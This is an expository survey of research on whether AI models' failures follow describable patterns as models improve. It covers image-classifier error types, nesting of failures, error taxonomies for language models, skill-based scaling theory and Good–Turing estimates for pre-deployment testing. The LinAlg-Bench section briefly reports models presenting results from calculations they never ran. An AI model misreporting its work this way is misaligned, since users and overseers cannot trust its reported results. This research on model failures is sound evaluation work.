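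But the error type doesn't predict which images will fail. The closest rule would be "the picture shows something from a class with close relatives", and 926 of the 1,000 classes belong to one of the groups. This rule would cover nearly all the fine-grained errors, but its precision for ViT-3B would be only about 2%, roughly the model's overall error rate. Like InfEmbed, the program also needs the correct label before it can sort an error. Users can still learn something from the types. If a classifier wrongly answers "cornet", the instrument is probably another brass one.

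A convincing explanation of one error may not help predict others. One of ViT-3B's major mistakes was calling a hammer a shovel. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, as the hammer was. This convincingly explains the mistake and suggests a rule that the model confuses upright hammers outdoors with shovels. However, no other hammer in the test set is upright or outdoors, so the rule covers only one known error, and measuring its precision would require more photographs.

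The trend may also depend on the source of the error types, which the expert panel drew up from the errors of two of the most accurate models of the time. If the panel had started from a 2012 classifier, it might have found other regularities, which later models' errors would fit less and less well. The list of non-prototypical images has the same bias because it contains only images that those two models got wrong, but with 36 images it is too short to explain much of the trend.

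The share of errors that can be explained also depends on the test images. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 clear photographs of single objects, selected because classifiers of the time misclassified them. On these images, the unexplained share again fell as accuracy rose, but Peychev and colleagues could explain at most half of the errors even for the best models.

Some of the explained errors may be mistakes in the labels, since people also confuse similar breeds and species. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test photographs and found that 38% had several correct labels and 4% had none. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and the smaller PaliGemma 2's rose from 37.1% to 47.9%. Part of each gain is automatic, because the researchers counted any answer as correct when an image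 had no valid label.

The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%. On the 1,894 images whose single new label contradicted the old one, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. EVA-02 had apparently learned some of the labellers' habits. A model can therefore score well on the old labels partly by repeating their errors, and some of a low-scoring model's apparent errors may be correct answers.

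### Weaknesses that most models share

To predict failures, a rule has to mention something that one can see in the picture. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, asked annotators to compare each of the 50,000 test photographs with three typical ones from the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, background or lighting, made the photograph different, and a program then used their written comments to pick out the main factor. For each factor, the study computed

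error ratio = error rate on images with that factor / overall error rate.

The ratios were similar across 2,200 models that differed in design, training data and training method. Models did worst when an object had an unusual texture, stood partly behind another object, or belonged to an unusual subcategory, such as a minivan among cars. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for these three factors were between 2.02 and 2.11. An unusual pose had little effect on accuracy.

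But these weaknesses cover few errors. The three factors were the main difference in only 949 of about 46,000 images, or 2%. With a ratio of about 2.1, a rule based on all three would cover about 4% of the transformer's errors, with a precision of about one third. In the two-part code, it would save roughly 130 of the 29,000 bits needed for a plain list of the errors. Some of the factors are also hard to check on a new image, since a person can't tell whether a texture is unusual without knowing what the object is.

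Part of the shared weakness may come from the labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the accuracy of ImageNet's original labels varied across the factors much as the best models' accuracy did.

### Do a better model's errors lie inside a weaker model's?

If models share weaknesses, the failure set of a more accurate model may be mostly a subset of a weaker model's. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, tested this on 66 ImageNet classifiers. For each pair they measured the *dominance probability*,

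P(the weaker model is right and the stronger model is wrong),

which is zero if the failure sets are perfectly nested. It was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of them. For comparison, two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% that made their mistakes independently would have a dominance probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The dominance probability can make nesting look more complete than it is, because it is always small when the stronger model makes few errors. Dividing it by the stronger model's error rate gives the share of that model's errors that are new, meaning that the weaker model doesn't make them. If the stronger model is 80% accurate, a dominance probability of 0.05 means that a quarter of its errors are new.

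The expert review allows the same calculation for much more accurate models. Vasudevan and colleagues also examined Greedy Soups, which is slightly more accurate than ViT-3B. It corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 apparent mistakes on images that ViT-3B had got right. Those 170 give a dominance probability below 0.01 across 20,000 images, but they are half of Greedy Soups' 341 apparent mistakes. The panel then removed 92 of the 341 because the answer was correct or the label was problematic. That leaves between 78 and 106 new mistakes among the final 249, or 31% to 43%. About 98% would be new if the two models' errors were unrelated, so their failures overlap heavily, although a large minority of the better model's failures are new.

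The mix of error types was similar in the two models. Fine-grained confusions made up 69% of Greedy Soups' mistakes and 64% of ViT-3B's, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant. A description of one model's errors by type therefore applied to the other model better than a list of misclassified images would have.

Different training seems to weaken the nesting. One of the four models used to build the 68-image test had never trained on ImageNet's labels. It had the lowest multi-label accuracy of the four, at 94.2%, but on 24 of the 68 images it was the only one that was right. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, also differs from the classifiers they studied.

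A rule written for an older model may not work on a better one, even with perfect nesting, where all the better model's errors are among the older model's, so developers have to measure it again. The rule in the earlier worked example caught 400 of a model's 500 errors. If a better model makes 100 errors, all among those 500, the old list of failures is very useful, because picking out 100 images from it takes about 360 bits, compared with 808 for a plain list drawn from the whole test set. The rule is less dependable. Its precision can only fall or stay the same, because it matches the same inputs and none of them is a new failure. Its coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which errors the better model has fixed. If the nesting is incomplete, the better model also has new failures that nobody had seen when the rule was written.

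### Vision-language models

Nesting can also be tested in recent models that answer questions about pictures. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) put 29,386 questions to each of 19 models from four families. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on every category with at least 20 questions. The larger model did better in about 75% of the comparisons. The smaller model led by five or more questions in 375 of 10,434, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller model led by that much in 9 of 666 comparisons. Three people checked a sample of 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly, and judged by majority vote that the larger model was really wrong on 84% of them. Most of the rest had bad or ambiguous labels.

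Some of these reversals were large. On a visual jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 84% of the questions correctly, while a 30-billion version answered 60% correctly. Of the larger model's 60 errors, 45 were on questions the smaller one got right. The 30-billion version uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which might explain its result, but a 32-billion version that uses all its parameters did almost as badly.

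The reversals were also partly predictable. They appeared in at least three of the four families for thirteen categories, and in all four for questions that require combining several views of a scene. Category names can therefore describe some of the places where nesting fails. The total of 375 is only a rough count, though, because just 133 of the cases were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Models in the same family also differ in more than size.

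In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) asked nine models released between 2017 and 2025 to describe 200 images. They recorded whether each model missed a relevant object, misnamed one, recognised one but left it out, or invented one. All four types of error had almost disappeared in the newest models.

The type of error that remained was relying on different parts of the image than people do, which Murlidaran and Eckstein detected by covering a third of the image at a time. A model can do this and still describe the image correctly. The newest models made so few other errors on the study's 200 images that we can't tell whether those errors follow a pattern.

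A larger study would probably need a model to label the errors, and such labels were still unreliable in 2026. In *MMErroR* (2026), the best of 12 models identified the type of a reasoning error in only 67% of cases. Saxena and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether 1,300 apparent errors were genuine. The two models agreed on 91% of them, mostly because both judged nearly all of them genuine. Their agreement scored 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

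## Do language models' errors follow a few patterns?

Unlike image classifiers, language models often write out their working, so a reader can look for the step where an answer went wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used this working to sort the errors of many models, on many tasks, into one list of types.

### From wrong answers to seventeen categories

The program ErrorMap shows a second language model the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. This analyst model lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and picks out the first major error, since later mistakes often follow from an early one. It then writes a short label for the error in its own words. For example, when asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active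 ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients in the reference answer. The analyst model labeled this "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

Next, the program arranges the labels in a tree. A language model reads a batch of up to 500 labels, proposes categories, and revises them as it reads further batches. It then assigns every label to a category. The program repeats this inside each category, up to three levels deep. One branch runs from "computation error" through "formula misapplication error" to "spatial geometry error".

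ErrorAtlas comes from running ErrorMap on about 7,000 wrong answers, roughly a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets cover mathematics, medicine, programming, tables and software tool use. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old. The top level of ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, and the ten largest contain 84% of the errors.

| Largest categories | What the model does | Share of errors |
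|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Leaves out something the task asked for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands what the task requires | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mislabels an object or concept | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Gets a calculation wrong | 8.5% |

The model produced 17 categories, but its instructions allowed no more than 25, so the list would have been short even if there were 200 kinds of error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report that the categories cover 95.2% of the errors. That is unsurprising, because "logical reasoning error", "factual error" and "incomplete reasoning" would together fit most wrong answers, whether from people or models.

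They put the accuracy of the assignments at 92%. They showed another model, Qwen2.5-72B, an error with its assigned category and a random other category, and asked which fit better. Guessing would score 50%. If Qwen always picks the assigned category when it is correct and half the time when it is wrong, a score of 92% means that 84% of the assignments are correct. If Qwen picks a wrong but plausible category over a random one three times in four, only 68% are.

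All of this depends on the analyst finding the right error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents, suggests that this is hard. The strongest model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels described different errors in a quarter of the pairs.

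One of their own examples has this problem. A model said that nine planes divide space into 166 regions, when the correct answer was 48. The analyst put this down to a formula that holds only for planes in general position, meaning that no special alignments reduce the count. That formula is

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6,

which gives 130 for nine planes, not 166. The diagnosis is therefore incomplete at best.

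The totals are probably more reliable than the individual labels. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors was close to one people made by hand. A second run with reworded instructions and a larger sample reproduced 88% of the original categories, but one with a smaller model and half the sample reproduced only 52%.

### How an answer is wrong, and which answers will be wrong

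The label "computation error" describes how an answer is wrong, but a user can't tell from it which calculations the model will get wrong or whether to trust the answer to a new question. As with the ImageNet error types, an analyst can name the type only after seeing the wrong answer.

In the two-part code, error types don't shorten the description of a failure set. The description only has to identify which inputs failed, and a type is extra information about an input already identified as a failure. Sending one of 17 types for every failure adds at most about four bits per failure.

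Some error types suggest a condition under which the error occurs. A unit conversion error can happen only when there are units to convert, so "questions that involve units" looks like a candidate rule. But ErrorMap examines only wrong answers, so it can't measure this rule's precision. A model that converts units correctly 99 times in 100 would still make some errors in this category.

The subject of a question also doesn't determine how a model will get it wrong. On three benchmarks that people consider hard because of the reasoning they require, about 44% of the errors were slips that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out part of the answer.

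Knowing what type of error a model makes can still help a developer who can't predict individual failures. For example, if the model often miscalculates, the developer can give it a calculator for every question.

### A tree of skills

Predicting failures requires starting from the questions and counting successes too. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with another tree, whose branches are skills instead of mistakes. A language model describes the skill that each benchmark question needs, without mentioning the question's particular content. EvalTree then groups similar descriptions, splits each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions, and has a language model summarise what each group has in common.

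The program then measures a model's accuracy at every node and works down from the top. It reports a node as a weakness if accuracy there is significantly below a threshold τ and the same is true of every child with enough questions to test. Suppose a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic operations. The program won't report "algebra" but will look for the weakness further down, perhaps in abstract algebra.

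On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements and 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. A rule that predicts failure on every such trigonometry question has a precision of 51%, and anyone can apply it to a new question without knowing the answer. The weaknesses also seem to be real, because extra training data aimed at those EvalTree found raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

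EvalTree builds its tree from the questions alone, so the descriptions it can use are fixed before anyone looks at a model's errors. This makes it a fair way to compare models of different sizes, although Zeng and colleagues did not set out to make that comparison. Such a comparison would have to avoid the fixed-threshold problem that affected HiBug2. EvalTree also tests many nodes without correcting for the number of tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when choosing τ.

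### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues rate tasks on 18 demand scales that don't depend on any one benchmark. Each scale has a written guide that runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Scales++* (2025) takes the same approach and uses GPT-4o to do the rating.

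Two of the scales measure something other than ability or knowledge. "Atypicality" is high for questions unlike any that the model may have memorised, and "Volume" is high for questions that bundle many small tasks together. For example, a model that gets 98% of simple additions right, independently of one another, will get a list of ten entirely right 82% of the time and a list of a hundred only 13% of the time, though no single addition is harder. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

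Zhou and colleagues profile a model by plotting its success against the demand on each of 18 scales and reading off an ability score for each. The scores change as models grow, but if each is rounded to one of six levels, the profile always takes about 47 bits to state (18 × log₂ 6). The best predictions of a model's success come from a trained assessor, which is more complicated than comparing abilities directly with demands.

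The assessors beat opaque predictors most clearly on unfamiliar tasks, probably because a rating of 3 for logical reasoning means the same thing on any test, while an opaque predictor can learn wording specific to one benchmark. But earlier predictors did poorly on such tasks, so beating them is not a high standard.

A profile of this kind helps least with failures on easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by an overlapping group of researchers also led by Zhou, examined this problem in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models failed more often on questions that people find hard, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely on the answers. The newer models also often gave a wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering. Those models are several generations old, so their error rates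 are out of date. The finding still matters for the method, because if a model sometimes fails when every demand is well within its abilities, its profile can't predict when.

Failures can also depend on the form of a question. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compare pairs of short programs that compute the same thing, one with a loop and the other with every step written out. Language models can give different answers for the two. In earlier work the paper cites, writing out the loop reduced accuracy more than any other rewriting the researchers tried that kept the program's result the same. A description based on subject or skills would treat the two programs as the same question.

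### Harder problems change the mix of errors

Linear algebra is an unusually clean test of how error types change, because one can make a problem bigger without changing the method. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) gave ten models 660 problems on 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices, with all tools switched off. Of the 6,600 answers, 1,156 were wrong. A chain of model judges classified the errors. The researchers checked 593 answers by hand, and the judges agreed with their labels on 92.6% of them.

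On 3×3 matrices, 33% of the errors had the right size but the wrong sign, and in 17% the model abandoned or invented the calculation. On 5×5 matrices, sign errors fell to 17% and abandoned or invented calculations rose to 47%. In a typical case, the model set up the problem correctly, wrote that it was complex, and then gave results from a program it had not run.

Agarwal and colleagues see this as a switch from one way of failing to another when a problem exceeds a model's working memory. But much of it comes from eigenvalue problems, which involve a determinant and then a difficult equation. By their figures, these problems account for at least 205 of the roughly 312 abandoned or invented calculations on 5×5 matrices. Sign errors also rose as the matrices grew, from 33 to about 114, but their share of errors fell because other errors increased faster.

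The conditions for failure in this study are easy to state, but how well they predict errors can depend on the model. All ten models fail nearly every problem that asks for the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix, and these problems account for about a quarter of all the errors in the study. When asked for the determinant of a 5×5 matrix, the four weakest models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fail at least 88% of the time, while the four strongest, including o1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, fail at most 26% of the time.

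Agarwal and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on these determinants, not by size. The four weakest models made 221 of the 270 sign errors, while Gemini 3.0 Pro made none. Since the weakest models also made many more errors overall, this is only weak evidence that better models make a different mix of errors.

The study also shows that a pattern can predict failures without explaining them. Models that always broke a determinant into smaller determinants mostly failed on 5×5 matrices, while most of the models that succeeded simplified the matrix row by row. But when Agarwal and colleagues told five models to switch to the row method, accuracy hardly improved. Mistral Large solved 27% of the problems it had failed before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5%.

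### The same kinds of error at different sizes

Comparing sizes within one family of models removes many other differences. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to school and competition mathematics questions from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. GPT-4o-mini gave each wrong answer up to five labels, and the researchers merged similar ones. The 20 most common kinds of failure occurred at about the same rates in these small models as in the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Part of the similarity may come from using GPT-4o-mini to label all the answers, and the models may have failed on different questions even though the rates were similar.

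Wu and colleagues then put small models' mistakes, with a critique of each, into a large model's prompt. They either used the kinds of mistake most common in the family or had the large model predict which kinds each question was likely to cause. Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.5% on MATH with ordinary worked examples, 84.0% with the family's common mistakes and 83.3% with the predicted ones. Trying to match mistakes to questions therefore did no better than using the common ones, although the model may have predicted badly.

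Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied less on a model's judgement in *ARBOR*. They used logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems, where a program can work out what follows from what. A language model translates each step of the reasoning into a formal statement, and fixed rules then identify 11 kinds of failure. These include deriving something that the earlier results don't support, abandoning an idea that could still have worked, and giving an answer that contradicts those results. Human experts confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that the rules found, but only 32% of the abandoned ideas.

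The study compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 250 questions, and all 11 kinds of error occurred at every size. Five kinds were significantly rarer per reasoning step in the 8-billion model than in the 1.7-billion model. One of these, reasoning from an idea the model had already rejected, became about half as common, and it was the only kind that fell significantly again at 32 billion. Answers that contradicted earlier results showed no clear change in frequency, but the estimates were uncertain enough that a sizeable fall is possible. In the 8-billion model, the odds of a wrong final answer were ten times as high when this error occurred.

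Accuracy on the planning problems rose from 3% to 57% over the same range. A model can therefore improve a great deal while its kinds of failure stay the same.

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, asked whether a small model goes wrong at the same stage each time it attempts a question. They ran Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B ten times per question and had Gemini 3 Pro place the first error in one of five stages: reading the question, understanding it, turning it into mathematics or logic, carrying out the steps, and writing the answer. They measured how spread out the errors were by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of errors at stage i, divided by its largest possible value. If nine of ten errors occur at one stage and the tenth at another, the index is 0.20.

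The average score ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the subject and the model. Lin and Huang treat anything below 0.4 as consistent, but errors that fell at random between two stages would also score about 0.4. Most of these errors did fall in two stages, turning the question into mathematics and carrying out the steps. The averages are below 0.4, so there is some real consistency, but only on a narrow set of questions where the larger model of the pair succeeded at least 60 percentage points more often. Lin and Huang did not measure the larger models' errors this way, so the result doesn't show whether consistency changes with size.

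*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports a type of error that becomes easier to distinguish from correct answers in larger models. In these errors, the right answer had at least a 20% probability, but the model began a different one. The study compared the probability of the most likely way to start the right answer in these cases and in cases the model got right. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 1.3 standard deviations at 0.8 billion parameters to 4.3 at 72 billion. Some gap is automatic, since the model started the right answer in only one of the two groups. Measuring the gap also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to warn of an error.

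### Which descriptions survive growth?

The kinds of error have stayed describable across the sizes researchers have compared, at least within a model family. Broad category names make this likely, since "draws a wrong inference" would fit the mistakes of any reasoner, including a person. *ARBOR*'s result is stronger than the others because it defines its categories exactly.

As models grow, how well we can still describe when they fail depends on why they fail. If a model fails because a question needs more steps than it can carry out reliably, the condition for failure is short and easy to check, such as a matrix being larger than a certain size. Only the threshold in that rule changes for a better model.

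Errors from missing knowledge are harder to describe in advance. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, a typical wrong answer carries one false premise through otherwise orderly reasoning. In its example, a small and a larger Qwen model write equally fluent explanations of the same length that differ on a single fact of anatomy. "False premise" describes the error, but predicting which questions will provoke it would take a list of the facts the model has wrong, and these may have little in common beyond being obscure. Larger models know more, so the list should get shorter as models grow, but there is no reason to expect it to become easier to summarise.

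## Why might failures become more varied as they become rarer?

One theory of how language models learn suggests that a better model fails less often, but that its failures come from a *long tail* of more numerous, rarer gaps in its knowledge and skills. The kinds of failure could therefore fragment even while the regions on a slice through image space merge.

### Skills learned in order of use

A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain both facts by proposing that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta and this section calls skills. A skill might be a single fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and a model either has it or doesn't.

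Models learn the most used skills first, because those reduce the loss most. The frequencies follow a power law, in which the share of inputs that need the kth most used skill is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. If α = 1, for example, inputs need the tenth skill a hundredth as often as the first.

Suppose that each input needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b if the model lacks the skill and a if the model has it. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

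L_n = a + (b − a) × Σ p_k, summing over all k > n.

For large n, we can replace the sum of k^−(α+1) with an integral, which equals n^−α / α. The avoidable part of the loss, L_n − a, therefore falls as n^−α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size. But if a model has to see a skill used some fixed number of times before learning it, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples. With α = 1, learning 100 times as many skills takes 100 times the parameters and 10,000 times the data.

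### How many gaps make up half the error?

Michaud and colleagues don't discuss how varied the remaining failures are, but one can infer it from their formula. After m more skills, the remaining error is proportional to (n + m)^−α. Setting this equal to half of n^−α gives

m = (2^(1/α) − 1) n.

Suppose a model has n skills, and the m most common skills it lacks account for half its remaining error. Then m grows in proportion to n, and with α = 1 the two are equal. In that case, a model that goes from 100 skills to 10,000 cuts its error a hundredfold, but m also rises from 100 to 10,000.

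The best rule about a single skill also covers a smaller share of the errors as the model learns more skills. After n skills, the most common missing skill accounts for about α/n of the errors. With α = 1, that is 1% after 100 skills and 0.01% after 10,000.

As the model learns more skills, such a rule needs a larger test set before it shortens the two-part code. With α = 1, about 0.6% of inputs need a missing skill after the model has learned 100 skills, and about 0.006% after 10,000. At the higher error rate, a 30-bit rule with perfect precision shortens the code by about 7 bits for each error it covers, before counting the rule's own length. It must therefore cover five errors, which requires a test set of about 84,000 inputs. At the lower rate, it needs to cover only three, but finding three errors that need the same skill takes about 490 million inputs.

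The size of the effect depends heavily on α, which Michaud and colleagues estimated for language models in two ways. First, they measured how quickly loss fell with model size in the Pythia family, which implies α ≈ 0.083. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend.

For the second estimate, they took 10,000 words and word pieces that the smallest model predicted correctly. They grouped those with similar loss gradients, on the theory that a model uses the same internal mechanism for them. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as k^−1.24, which would make α about 0.24.

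| α | Error left after learning 100 times as many skills | Missing skills behind half the error, n = 100 | The same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (illustration) | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.24 (group sizes) | 33% | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| 0.083 (loss curve) | 68% | 423,000 | 42 million |

Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the grouping method at 0.2 or more, so they regard the two estimates as compatible. But the difference between them changes the calculated number of gaps by a factor of 250, so the absolute numbers are unreliable. The growth in proportion to n is more dependable, because it holds for any α as long as the power law continues.

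That condition is hard to check because the groups contain only predictions the model got right, and the argument depends on the frequencies of skills the model lacks. The loss curve also measures prediction of ordinary text. What people ask chatbots for differs from what a random web page contains, so the failures they encounter could follow a power law with a different α, or no power law.

### Do models learn in discrete steps?

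Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial task that satisfies its assumptions. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

On real text, the loss dropped at one particular model size for only some words. For most words, it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because predicting most words takes several skills. They concede that describing the whole process as smooth might be simpler.

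Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide stronger evidence that models learn in steps. They ran more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on an individual token typically stayed level, dropped over a short interval, then levelled off again. The drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the researchers could reconstruct the shape of the overall loss curve from the distribution of these learning times alone.

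But this study counts tokens, not skills. A thousand tokens that a model learns late may all require the same skill, or each may require a different one. The model's earlier failures on those tokens would be easier to describe if they all came from one missing skill.

Fitting loss curves can't settle the question either. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared formulas on 20 combinations of model size and data, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A formula derived from the quantization model had less than half the typical error of the standard Chinchilla formula, with one fewer adjustable number. A version with a more gradual transition between being limited by parameters and being limited by data fit even better. This supports the way the quantization model combines the two limits, but other mechanisms could produce the same smooth curve.

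The answer may depend on the data. Brill's *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (2024) uses a theory from physics in which a dataset forms either one dominant smooth surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A model would have a list of distinct skills to learn only in the second case.

### Competition between skills

Frequency doesn't fully determine when a model learns a skill. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and progress on it sped up just as the network finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

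In the *Geometry model*, each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and some training methods mostly follow whichever skill currently has the largest gradient. The *Resource model* keeps only this competition. If uᵢ is the unlearned part of skill i, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for wasted effort. As the common skills approach completion, the sum shrinks and the rare ones speed up. The *Domino model* simplifies further and has skills learned strictly one after another.

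The Resource model still has a long tail of failures, although skills can now be partly learned. Because the denominator is the same for every skill, Liu and colleagues can show that uᵢ = C^pᵢ, where all skills share the same C, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training. When 1% of one skill remains unlearned, 63% of a skill ten times rarer remains. The boundary between learned and unlearned skills is therefore gradual. If frequencies follow a power law without end, this boundary keeps its shape as it moves towards rarer skills, so the number of gaps that account for half the error still grows in proportion to how far the boundary has moved. The inference therefore depends more on a power law and separate skills than on sudden learning.

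Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found this sort of blurred boundary in a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The frequencies of board positions followed a power law, and the program's errors increased gradually as positions became rarer. On two of the four games, however, the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. They had improved on frequent positions near the end of the game but become worse on more important early ones. A larger model can therefore lose skills that a smaller one had, so some of its failures can be new.

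### Many gaps, one rule

A long list of missing skills can still have a short description. In the quantization model, a trained model fails on every input that needs a skill rarer than the nth most common one. This rule has perfect coverage and precision, and only n changes for a better model.

This is hard to apply because someone would have to identify the skill that a new input needs and estimate how often the training text used it. Counting mentions might work for a fact about a named person, but reasoning skills are harder to count. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the skills researchers extract from a trained model often aren't interpretable. Difficulty is also a poor proxy for rarity. AlphaZero did worse on the rare positions in Connect Four, even though a conventional search program solves those much faster than the common ones.

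Missing skills may also share a cause. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent when some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model that can't keep track of negation, for instance, may make mistakes with contracts, logic puzzles and medical notes. A single rule about negation would then describe many failures that appear different.

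Some causes of failure don't go away with more training. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model so that a given architecture can't express some tasks, however often they occur. This could reverse the trend towards variety. Suppose α = 1 and another 0.1% of inputs need something the architecture can't do. Once a model has learned 100 skills, that limitation causes about 14% of its errors. Once it has learned 10,000, errors from the long tail of unlearned skills have fallen a hundredfold, and the limitation causes about 94%. A rule describing the limitation would therefore cover far more of the stronger model's failures than the weaker one's.

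Whether failures become more varied therefore depends on whether the remaining gaps are independent of one another. Missing facts probably are, mostly. But in one study, all ten models nearly always failed eigenvalue problems on 5×5 matrices, which looks more like a shared limitation.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Testers can measure variety without a theory of skills. The *Good–Turing* method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines this estimate as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If testers have collected 400 failures and 60 are each the only one of their kind, the next failure has about a 60/400 = 15% chance of being a new kind.

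This works because each of the 400 failures was equally likely to come last, and the last one would have been new to the testers only if it was one of the 60. This assumes that failures come independently from a fixed population, such as a month's user requests.

A small sample leaves much uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to errors on arbitrary facts, quotes a guarantee that holds for any population. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N items is within

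1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true chance. For 400 failures and 95% confidence, that is 26 percentage points either way, so the true chance could be as high as 41%. With 10,000 failures the margin is 5 points. The estimate is usually closer than this worst case.

The method estimates the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind, but not how many kinds remain unseen. A 15% chance could come from a hundred unseen kinds or a million. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the failures. If they sorted 400 failures into 17 broad categories, there would be hardly any singletons, but if they gave each failure its own label, all 400 would be singletons. Comparing models therefore requires using the same sorting scheme and the same number of failures for each.

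Under those conditions, Good–Turing could test the long-tail argument directly. With α = 1 and 400 failures from each model, the quantization model implies that the next failure would be of a new kind about 44% of the time for a model with 100 skills and 99% of the time for one with 10,000. If the stronger model also had the architectural limitation described above, the 99% would fall to about 6%, because most of its failures would be of one kind.

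Developers can also use such estimates to decide when to stop testing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who runs an AI agent on one task after another, records each new kind of failure, and wants to release the agent once the chance of a new kind in the next session is below some limit. An ordinary confidence bound recalculated after every session will eventually be low by luck, so the researchers derive a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

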